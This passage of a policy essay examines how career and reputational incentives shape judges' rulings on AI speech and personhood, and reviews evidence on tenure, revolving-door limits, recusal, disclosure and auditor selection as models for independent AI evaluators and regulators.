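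Conway had no binding precedent to follow. She relied partly on a separate opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide what to remove. Barrett didn't answer the question, and other courts don't have to follow her opinion.

Conway based her narrow ruling on timing. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and a brief from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, urged her to wait for evidence. Waiting also made a quick reversal less likely. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled before any appeals court considered the ruling.

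But Conway also went further than she needed to by writing in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 case about a talking cat. Character AI's lawyers had dismissed that precedent as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

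In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman is scathing about the ruling. He points out that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself, and argues that words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. He thinks the new technology confused Judge Conway. Her caution therefore didn't protect her from criticism, at least from free-speech lawyers. Promotion is an unlikely motive for her, since the Free Speech Center describes her as a senior judge.

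The speech question is still open. In October 2026, a widow was disputing OpenAI's free-speech defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A ruling by Judge Jed Rakoff in February 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a judge's motive from a broad statement. A defendant in a fraud case wanted his conversations with Claude kept secret, like conversations with a lawyer. Hiltzik reports that Rakoff rejected this partly because Anthropic's terms of use let it disclose users' conversations. That reason might have been enough, but Rakoff also wrote that a trusting human relationship could not exist between a user and an AI platform. He is well known for his essays on law and technology, so he could have written this to be quoted. He could also have added it so that the ruling would survive if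 an appeals court rejected his other reasoning, as judges routinely do.

### Who may sue for an AI

In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from changing its software. He said he had identified four autonomous entities in it, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the changes would harm or destroy them. Judge Daniel Richardson denied the request the same day.

Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) explains that Brunell couldn't bring claims for the entities because he had no legal relationship with them and was not a licensed lawyer. His own claimed loss seemed to be income, which money could compensate for later, so it didn't justify an emergency order.

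Richardson listed what Brunell would have needed to establish, including that the entities existed as autonomous beings, had free will and had rights that outweighed OpenAI's control of its software. He decided none of these points, and referred to the possible clients as "someone/something else". He had little discretion over the emergency order, because the general rule against suing on another's behalf is well established. He left the case open and promised a hearing once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI.

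This ground may not always be available. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024) suggests that a court could appoint a guardian to represent an AI, as courts do for children. A judge would find it harder to avoid the main question if the AI had a lawyer and an appointed guardian.

### What a judge stands to lose

A judge who grants an AI legal status risks ridicule immediately and reversal within a year or two, while one who refuses risks later generations thinking she was on the wrong side. Forrest illustrates the second risk by placing AI in a history of American courts that first denied rights to groups of people and later recognised them. She argues that when nobody can tell whether an AI is sentient, the "ethical tie" should go to the AI.

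Forrest was a federal trial judge in New York, so her essay shows that at least one person who has done the job thinks in these terms. But by the time she wrote it, she had left the bench, was leading a law firm's digital technology practice, and had a book on AI minds forthcoming. This gave her professional reasons to take the subject seriously, and sitting judges may see it differently.

She also expects trial judges to have unusual influence. People suing on behalf of an AI would probably ask for a court order rather than money, so a judge, not a jury, would decide. Appeals courts would defer to that judge's findings of fact, and the technology might be obsolete before the Supreme Court could hear the case. If she is right, the first judge to recognise an AI could become famous with less risk of reversal than usual. The effect of that prospect would be hard to measure, as with other legacy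 incentives.

An AI can't vote for a judge, hire her or complain if she rules against it. In Leaver's model, regulators favour firms that can publicise the regulators' mistakes. An AI can't do this, though users like Brunell can complain on its behalf. AI companies have much more influence, but the ruling they want depends on the case.

| Question | Why a company might want "yes" | Why a company might want "no" |
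|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot's output the company's speech? | It gains a free-speech defence | It can deny being the publisher if someone sues for defamation |
| Can an AI be an author? | Whoever owns the AI might own what it produces | It can freely copy works that rivals' AIs produce |
| Is an AI a person? | The AI might take the blame for harm | It can keep changing, selling and deleting its models |

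Goldman thinks Character AI's lawyers relied on users' rights to avoid saying who was speaking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a think-tank report that opposes AI personhood, Ehrett (2026) warns that personhood could shield companies from liability. By contrast, Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. A judge who wants the industry's approval, or a later job with a law firm that serves it, therefore can't please it by always giving the same answer.

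Three AI cases are too few to test these ideas. Even if judges granted status in 30 percent of such cases, there would be no grant in three cases about a third of the time. In 2021 the law professor Nadia Banteka surveyed US decisions on extending legal personality, which gives a broader base. But such a survey mainly covers the reasons judges give, and judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment didn't mention in their written reasons a factor that seemed to sway them. The closest substitutes for AI cases are cases about animals and rivers, which, like AIs, can't vote or hire anyone.

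### Chimpanzees and an elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, has asked New York courts to release captive animals through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Habeas corpus lets someone else file on a prisoner's behalf, so the courts couldn't dispose of these cases the way Richardson disposed of Brunell's request, and had to consider whether the animal was a person.

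An intermediate appeals court ruled that a chimpanzee called Tommy was not a legal person, because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. That ruling constrained trial judges. In 2015, Judge Barbara Jaffe ordered a hearing about two other chimpanzees. Her order included the words "writ of habeas corpus", which the press took to mean that she had recognised the chimpanzees as persons. She struck out the words the next day, perhaps out of embarrassment or perhaps just to correct a misleading order. She later ruled against the chimpanzees, citing the earlier decision, though she wrote that such efforts might succeed one day. Alexander and colleagues quote her description of personhood as "all-or-nothing".

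In 2018, New York's highest court refused to hear another appeal about Tommy and a chimpanzee called Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal but wrote separately that the question was a "deep dilemma of ethics and policy that demands our attention", as Ehrett recounts. This is close to what a legacy incentive would produce. Fahey wrote more than the case required, couldn't be reversed, and had to retire at the end of 2021 because of his age. His opinion also carried little risk for him, since it changed nothing for the chimpanzees. But he wrote that he had struggled with the court's decision in 2015 not to hear a similar appeal, so conscience explains his opinion at least as well.

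In 2022 the same court held, by five votes to two, that habeas corpus does not protect Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Fear of reversal can't explain the majority's votes, because no higher court was likely to review how New York's top court read its own state's law. The majority reasoned that extending habeas corpus to her would disrupt society, though it may also have feared ridicule.

One of the two dissenters, Rowan Wilson, became the state's chief judge in 2023. This suggests that voting to free an elephant needn't ruin a judge's career, but it is weak evidence that the vote helped. Two of the six judges who remained after the previous chief judge left had dissented, so if the governor had picked one of them at random, she would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing a dissenter. Politics is a better explanation. The state senate had just rejected her first nominee, whom many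 Democrats considered too conservative, and Wilson was one of the court's leading liberals. The other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, kept her existing job. Anthony Cannataro, who voted with the majority, served as acting chief judge but didn't get the permanent post.

### Rivers in India

In March 2017, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named public officials as their guardians. The state government objected, partly because it wasn't clear who would pay if a river flooded and the victims sued. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

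The risk of reversal was therefore real, but it didn't seem to deter Rajiv Sharma, one of the two judges responsible. He helped to declare animals legal persons in 2018, and did so again in 2019 after moving to another High Court. This is consistent with him caring more about a cause, or about being remembered for one, than about what a higher court thinks. He retired without reaching the Supreme Court, as most High Court judges do.

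Recognising a river as a legal person is also a smaller step than it sounds. Alexander and colleagues explain that the legal person in such cases is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, much like a company. A court or legislature that creates such a person can also dissolve it. Recognising an AI as a natural person, the category humans belong to, would be much harder to undo.

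### Taking the question away from judges

Some American states have decided in advance that AI is not a person. Idaho passed a law to this effect in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and all three laws also cover animals. According to Ehrett, Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring that AI systems may not be considered conscious or self-aware, and whether they are is a scientific question as well as a legal one. In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar bill in September 2026. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

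These laws make it easy for state judges to deny AIs personhood. A judge in Idaho who rules against an AI can say the legislature left her no choice, which protects her from ridicule now and from some of the blame later. Legislators have incentives too, and voting against AI personhood carries little political risk while AIs have no constituency. State laws also can't control how federal judges read the Constitution or federal statutes, so they would have made no difference to Thaler's case or to the free-speech argument in *Garcia*.

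Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, propose changing who decides whether an AI has become a natural person. They argue that states should create a fair and scientifically informed procedure for the decision. They suggest criteria such as reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, consciousness, and the ability to make and keep promises, but leave the final list to lawmakers. They don't think any current system qualifies. An AI that could keep promises might be able to bear legal duties, a test that Tommy the chimpanzee failed.

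Setting criteria before anyone applies would give a judge less room to rule for praise and less reason to fear personal blame. Alexander and Simon also try to make granting status less risky. They argue that the law could still require an off-switch for an AI person, because pausing the system while preserving its data would restrict its liberty without ending its existence. If they are right, a judge's mistake in recognising a dangerous system would be less disastrous.

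Whoever ran the procedure would still face difficult judgements. Scientists disagree about what would count as evidence of consciousness in a machine, and the best-qualified experts may have ties to the company that built it. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a single applicant. Brunell named four entities in the same software, and Alexander and Simon argue that a chatbot persona with consistent traits doesn't yet have the lasting identity needed to hold it to a promise.

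## What is known about rules that insulate decision-makers

Insulating rules weaken the link between a decision and what the decision-maker personally gains or loses from it. Life tenure, cooling-off periods and bans on owning shares all do this. These rules leave a judge's or official's discretion intact, whereas criteria fixed in advance reduce it. Courts, regulators and auditors have used insulating rules for decades, so researchers have been able to measure some of the effects. Most of the independence rules now proposed for AI are modeled on them.

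### Tenure and removal

A judge with life tenure doesn't need to be reappointed, but she can still hope for promotion and care what colleagues think. A single fixed term also removes that need, but the official will want work afterwards. In India, the prospect of such work seems to have influenced Supreme Court justices' rulings. A single term therefore probably works better alongside limits on later jobs.

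Many US regulators used to have a weaker kind of protection. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, because it considered their work mainly legislative and judicial. In March 2025, President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court sided with him and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

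Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Constitution's text and history, but he also made an argument about incentives. Officials the president can dismiss answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Without that chain, voters can't tell whom to blame for a bad decision. Roberts also doubted that protection from dismissal produces neutral experts. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that it often results only in "increased subservience to congressional direction". If he is right, officials protected from the president may depend on Congress instead.

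The ruling makes it hard to create an independent US agency with power over AI. As the Congressional Research Service explains, an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them in-house or sues them in federal court. An agency that licensed AI models would do at least one of these things, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will, even if its statute protected them.

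The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled for a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, by five votes to four according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Neither reading helps a new AI agency much, since it would have no such tradition.

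Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The majority would have to persuade at least one member of the other party. But the president could fire both of those members, leaving the commission unable to act. This would keep new models off the market if developers needed the commission's approval, and would end oversight if they didn't.

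The ruling leaves room for agencies that exercise no executive power, so a body that only tested models and published the results might fall outside it. Congress could also put the testers in its own branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves one 15-year term and can't be removed by the president. Such an office could embarrass a developer with its findings but couldn't block a release. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has neither protection. Its career testers have civil service tenure, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court's reasoning may affect that too.

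### Limits on later jobs

Cooling-off periods address a career incentive that tenure leaves in place. For a year after leaving, senior US federal officials may not contact their former agency about official business on someone else's behalf. They can still take an industry job immediately and give advice behind the scenes.

The ban applies only to officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used the threshold to test whether officials held down their pay to avoid the ban. In payroll data on 22 million federal employees, they found 33 agencies where salaries clustered just below the threshold. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay exempt.

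The SEC was exempt from this ban until 2013, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had worsened, then did more enforcement. This suggests that the hope of an outside job had made them lenient, in contrast to the earlier finding that SEC lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages. But the change could partly reflect who remained above the threshold, since the lawyers most interested in private work had a reason to stay below it.

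Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model to estimate the effects of changing the ban. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The estimated effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by earning slightly less. Congressional staff seem to do the same. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that their salaries clustered below the threshold for a similar one-year lobbying ban.

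Some US states have passed laws limiting the jobs utility commissioners can take after leaving office. A commissioner who hopes to work for a power company might let it charge more, so these limits should lower prices. States adopted the laws in different years, and *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long 2012) uses this variation to compare electricity prices with and without them from 1960 to 1996. Industrial prices were 5 to 9 percent lower in the first four years after a law was adopted, but the difference then faded. Residential and commercial prices did not change significantly.

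The temporary effect may be smaller than it looks. In the five years before a law, industrial prices in the same states were already 3 to 4 percent below the baseline, although that gap was not statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because regulators eventually had to let companies pass on rising costs, or because the companies found other ways to influence them. The laws covered most public employees, so states probably didn't adopt them in response to electricity prices.

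The same study looked at 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, and the sample average was under seven years. They were also less likely to take private-sector jobs. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise.

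Revolving-door laws had the opposite effect on time in office among state legislators. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states that adopted limits on lobbying by former legislators at different times between 1968 and 2022. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1 percent to about 2 percent. But incumbents became more likely to run again, and the average number of new candidates fell by 0.14 from 0.92. The chance that a candidate would run unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31 percent.

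The type of restriction may explain the difference. A legislator who stays another term only postpones the cooling-off period, while a commissioner who can't work on her old cases after leaving adds to those cases every year she stays. An AI official who couldn't join any developer she had ruled on would be in the commissioner's position, so it would make the most sense for her career to leave before her first big decision.

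Moderate candidates were the most likely to stay away after a state restricted the jobs legislators could take after leaving office. Fisman and colleagues explain that people with strong ideological reasons to hold office care less about what they will earn later. If the same is true of AI regulators, a strict rule could leave an agency with applicants who already have firm views about how dangerous AI is. The evidence on how these rules affect the quality of politicians is less clear. Fisman and colleagues found mixed results for legislators' education, while a study of Italian local politicians found that similar limits led to better-educated officeholders.

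A short ban may also do little when the private salary is very high. In the earlier example, refusing to release Kestrel cost Marsh an average of $160,000 in future pay over four years. If she had to stay on a government salary for the first of those years, the refusal would still cost her $120,000. A two-year wait would reduce this to $80,000, but it would also make the government job less attractive to good engineers. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* recommends varying the limits by agency and by the official's new role in the private sector. A government could then at least treat a tester who becomes a safety researcher differently from one who becomes a lobbyist.

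### Recusal and divestment

US judges must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a party, but this rule works only if they notice the conflict. The Wall Street Journal compared about 700 federal judges' financial disclosures with court dockets and found that 131 had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares (ABA Journal, *131 federal judges oversaw cases*, 2021). One judge in Texas heard 138 of those cases. Some judges said their screening software had missed conflicts because company names were misspelt. Others wrongly thought that the rule didn't cover accounts run by a money manager.

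About two-thirds of the rulings on contested motions favoured the judge's financial interests. This doesn't prove bias, because large companies may win most such motions anyway. The courts' administrators replied that the cases made up less than 0.03 percent of civil suits in the period. But most civil suits don't involve a company in which the judge has shares, so a better comparison would be with the number of times judges had a conflict and withdrew.

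Chief Justice Roberts called for more rigorous ethics training, according to the ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?*, and in 2022 Congress required the courts to put judges' disclosures online. Online disclosure makes violations easier to find, but it doesn't change which shares require a judge to recuse. Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov (2021) found in *Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations* that judges who owned shares in other companies from the same industry as a large corporate litigant were more likely to rule for the litigant, and that the people suing it received less.

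Because cases were assigned at random, these judges didn't choose their lawsuits. They may still differ from other judges, though, since people who buy shares in an industry may already think well of it. The researchers tried to address this by looking separately at large stakes. If the effect is real, a judge who owns shares in one AI company could be biased in a suit against another, and the one-share rule usually wouldn't disqualify her.

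Selling all individual shares would solve both problems, and US law lets officials and judges postpone the tax if they reinvest in approved assets such as broad funds. The financial interest they keep through such funds is usually small. If a judge has $500,000 in a fund that holds 5 percent of its assets in one AI company, and her ruling cuts the company's value by 2 percent, she loses $500. A regulator might lose far more by spoiling her chance of a job there. A judge gives up little by divesting because she can own something else instead, but an AI researcher paid largely in a developer's shares has much more to give up before joining a panel.

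### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves a conflict in place and relies on other people to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well this works in an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain describes in a dissertation. Students saw each jar for about ten seconds and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them written suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. For some of the advisers who were paid more for high guesses, a note in bold type disclosed to the student how the adviser was paid.

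The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they had no conflict, $20.16 when they had a hidden conflict, and $24.16 when the note disclosed the conflict. To correct the advice, a student would have had to subtract about $2 when the conflict was hidden and $6 when it was disclosed. Students subtracted too little and earned less with disclosure than without it.

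*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) suggests two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Disclosure can also pressure people to follow the advice. In one experiment, participants chose between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other. When an adviser with a conflict recommended the worse lottery, 52 percent of participants followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was weaker if they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone else.

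In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to lose or faced penalties. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that those results apply outside the laboratory, because participants could see unusually clearly that an adviser had lied. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and patients can rarely prove otherwise. Cain, who worked on the original experiments, has a stake in this argument, but the objection fits AI evaluation well because a biased reading of an ambiguous safety test is hard to tell from an honest mistake.

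When METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, readers couldn't know how much to adjust METR's estimate of the company's progress, if at all. Having a colleague review that person's work was a more useful safeguard. Disclosure may do more good before a conflict arises, since Loewenstein and colleagues note that it generally helps by changing the behaviour of those who have to disclose. An evaluator might turn down a consulting contract, for instance, rather than list it in every report.

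### Open deliberation

Publishing what officials say to each other could make them prepare better or make them afraid to disagree. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would be published after about five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse how the discussions changed. They compared newer members with more experienced ones, because career concerns models predict that people with short records have a stronger incentive to demonstrate their ability.

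The study found evidence that openness increased both discipline and conformity. Its measure of how much each member influenced the discussion suggested that the discipline effect was stronger, so openness probably helped on balance. But the policy changed for everyone at once, so other things that affected newer members differently could account for part of the result. A member can also have more influence in a meeting without the committee setting a better interest rate.

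An AI safety board could publish its transcripts after a year or two, when the details of a model would be less valuable to rivals. This would expose members who hadn't read the evidence. It would also let a developer see who had argued for restricting its model, which could worry a member who hoped to work for that developer. Simultaneous voting would make it harder for members to copy each other's votes, but it wouldn't reduce that worry.

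### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common fund, re-measured some readings and rewarded accuracy. A similar scheme for AI could charge every large developer a fee and assign evaluators by lot. If two of ten qualified evaluators were lenient, a developer that chose its own could always hire a lenient one, but a lottery would assign it one only a fifth of the time. More importantly, being lenient would not win an evaluator future business.

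Checks on the results could work as they did in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests and misreports five of them. A second team that reran ten tests at random would have about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. Some AI tests give slightly different results each time, so the second team would need to know how much variation to expect.

A lottery would have less effect if only a few evaluators were qualified. A developer could also be slow to give access to an evaluator it disliked, or object that a stranger chosen at random was a security risk. Evaluators chosen by lottery could still hope for a job at the developer or want to stay friendly with people who work there.

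New US laws on independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems against set criteria, mostly let companies choose their evaluator. The table uses the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state can designate verifiers that show expertise and independence, but no company has to use one |
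| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission can study whether verifiers would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would offer a voluntary licence to verifiers that are independent of the AI industry |
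| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department |

Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory. But as Charnock and colleagues note, its law requires the developer to hire the auditor, which is close to the system that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Under the federal bill, a department whose secretary the president can fire would control who could become a verifier.

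### Independence rules for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these rules. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also urge research into alternatives to payment by the audited company.

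Their model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to inspect financial auditors. The Supreme Court weakened the board's own insulation in 2010 by ending a rule that had kept the SEC from dismissing board members without cause. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners without cause too. A similar AI body would give auditors more protection from developers than it would have from the White House.

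Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work inside a developer keep editorial control of their reports. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, in serious cases, to a government body. This would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from growing close to the people she works with every day. Kalkar and colleagues see the spread of "embedded" assessment as an early sign of capture.

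Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect the developer's secrets. Such a clause would presumably stop an evaluator from joining a rival of the developer she had assessed. If it didn't also stop her from joining that developer, the developer could become her most obvious next employer. The clause would then strengthen her incentive to favor the developer, which cooling-off periods normally weaken.

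The European Union's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel on AI to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and it makes their declarations of interests public. The panel can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms.

The panel rule covers current ties to industry but not the hope of a later job, and members who want a second term have a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. The rule could also leave the panel with less expertise, as happened to FDA committees when Congress tightened their conflict-of-interest rules, because AI companies employ many of the people who know most about the largest models.

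Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, but the money comes from more than 3,000 firms, nearly all of which have to belong, so FINRA doesn't need to please any one of them. If five AI developers shared the cost of a similar body equally, each would provide 20 percent of its budget. Compulsory fees would prevent a company from leaving in protest, but all five could still want the same lenient standard.

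A private body can pay salaries closer to those in industry, and the president doesn't appoint its staff. But a government agency would probably still need final authority. The SEC approves the rules of FINRA, a private body that regulates brokers, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision.

### The case against insulation

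All these rules protect bad decisions as well as good ones. Suppose Marsh has life tenure, no shares and no wish to work in industry. If she wrongly believes that society would lose 1,000 in a disaster rather than 100, she will refuse any model with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, when the right threshold is 4.8 percent. If she believes society would lose only 10, she will accept a risk of up to 33 percent. Neither mistake comes from a personal incentive, so insulation won't correct it, and tenure prevents anyone from replacing her.

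Insulated officials may also neglect the people they are supposed to serve. Law and Long found that residential electricity prices were about 4.5 percent lower in states that elected their utility commissioners than in states that appointed them, with no clear difference for industrial or commercial customers. Since households have most of the votes, the lower prices seem to reflect accountability to voters. They could also reflect pandering, if they left companies with too little money to maintain the network.

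These rules can also exclude the people best able to judge. One study found less expertise among utility commissioners under such rules, and another found fewer moderate candidates, but neither measured whether decisions got worse as a result. A panel that knows too little to question a developer's test results has to rely on the developer, even if no member has ever taken its money.

Making officials easy to dismiss has drawbacks. In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dismissal also improves accountability only if voters can see what the official did and why, which they can't when a testing office keeps its results secret and takes informal requests from the White House.

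Under Maskin and Tirole's conditions, insulation suits technical questions where the public is slow to learn whether a decision was right. Whether Kestrel's safeguards work is such a question, but how much danger to accept in return for its benefits is not. A government could therefore split Marsh's job. Protected testers would measure the danger and publish their findings, and a minister whom voters could remove would decide whether to release the model. The minister might still appoint a sympathetic head of testing or cut the testers' budget, so the testers would need a fixed term and secure funding as well as the right to publish.
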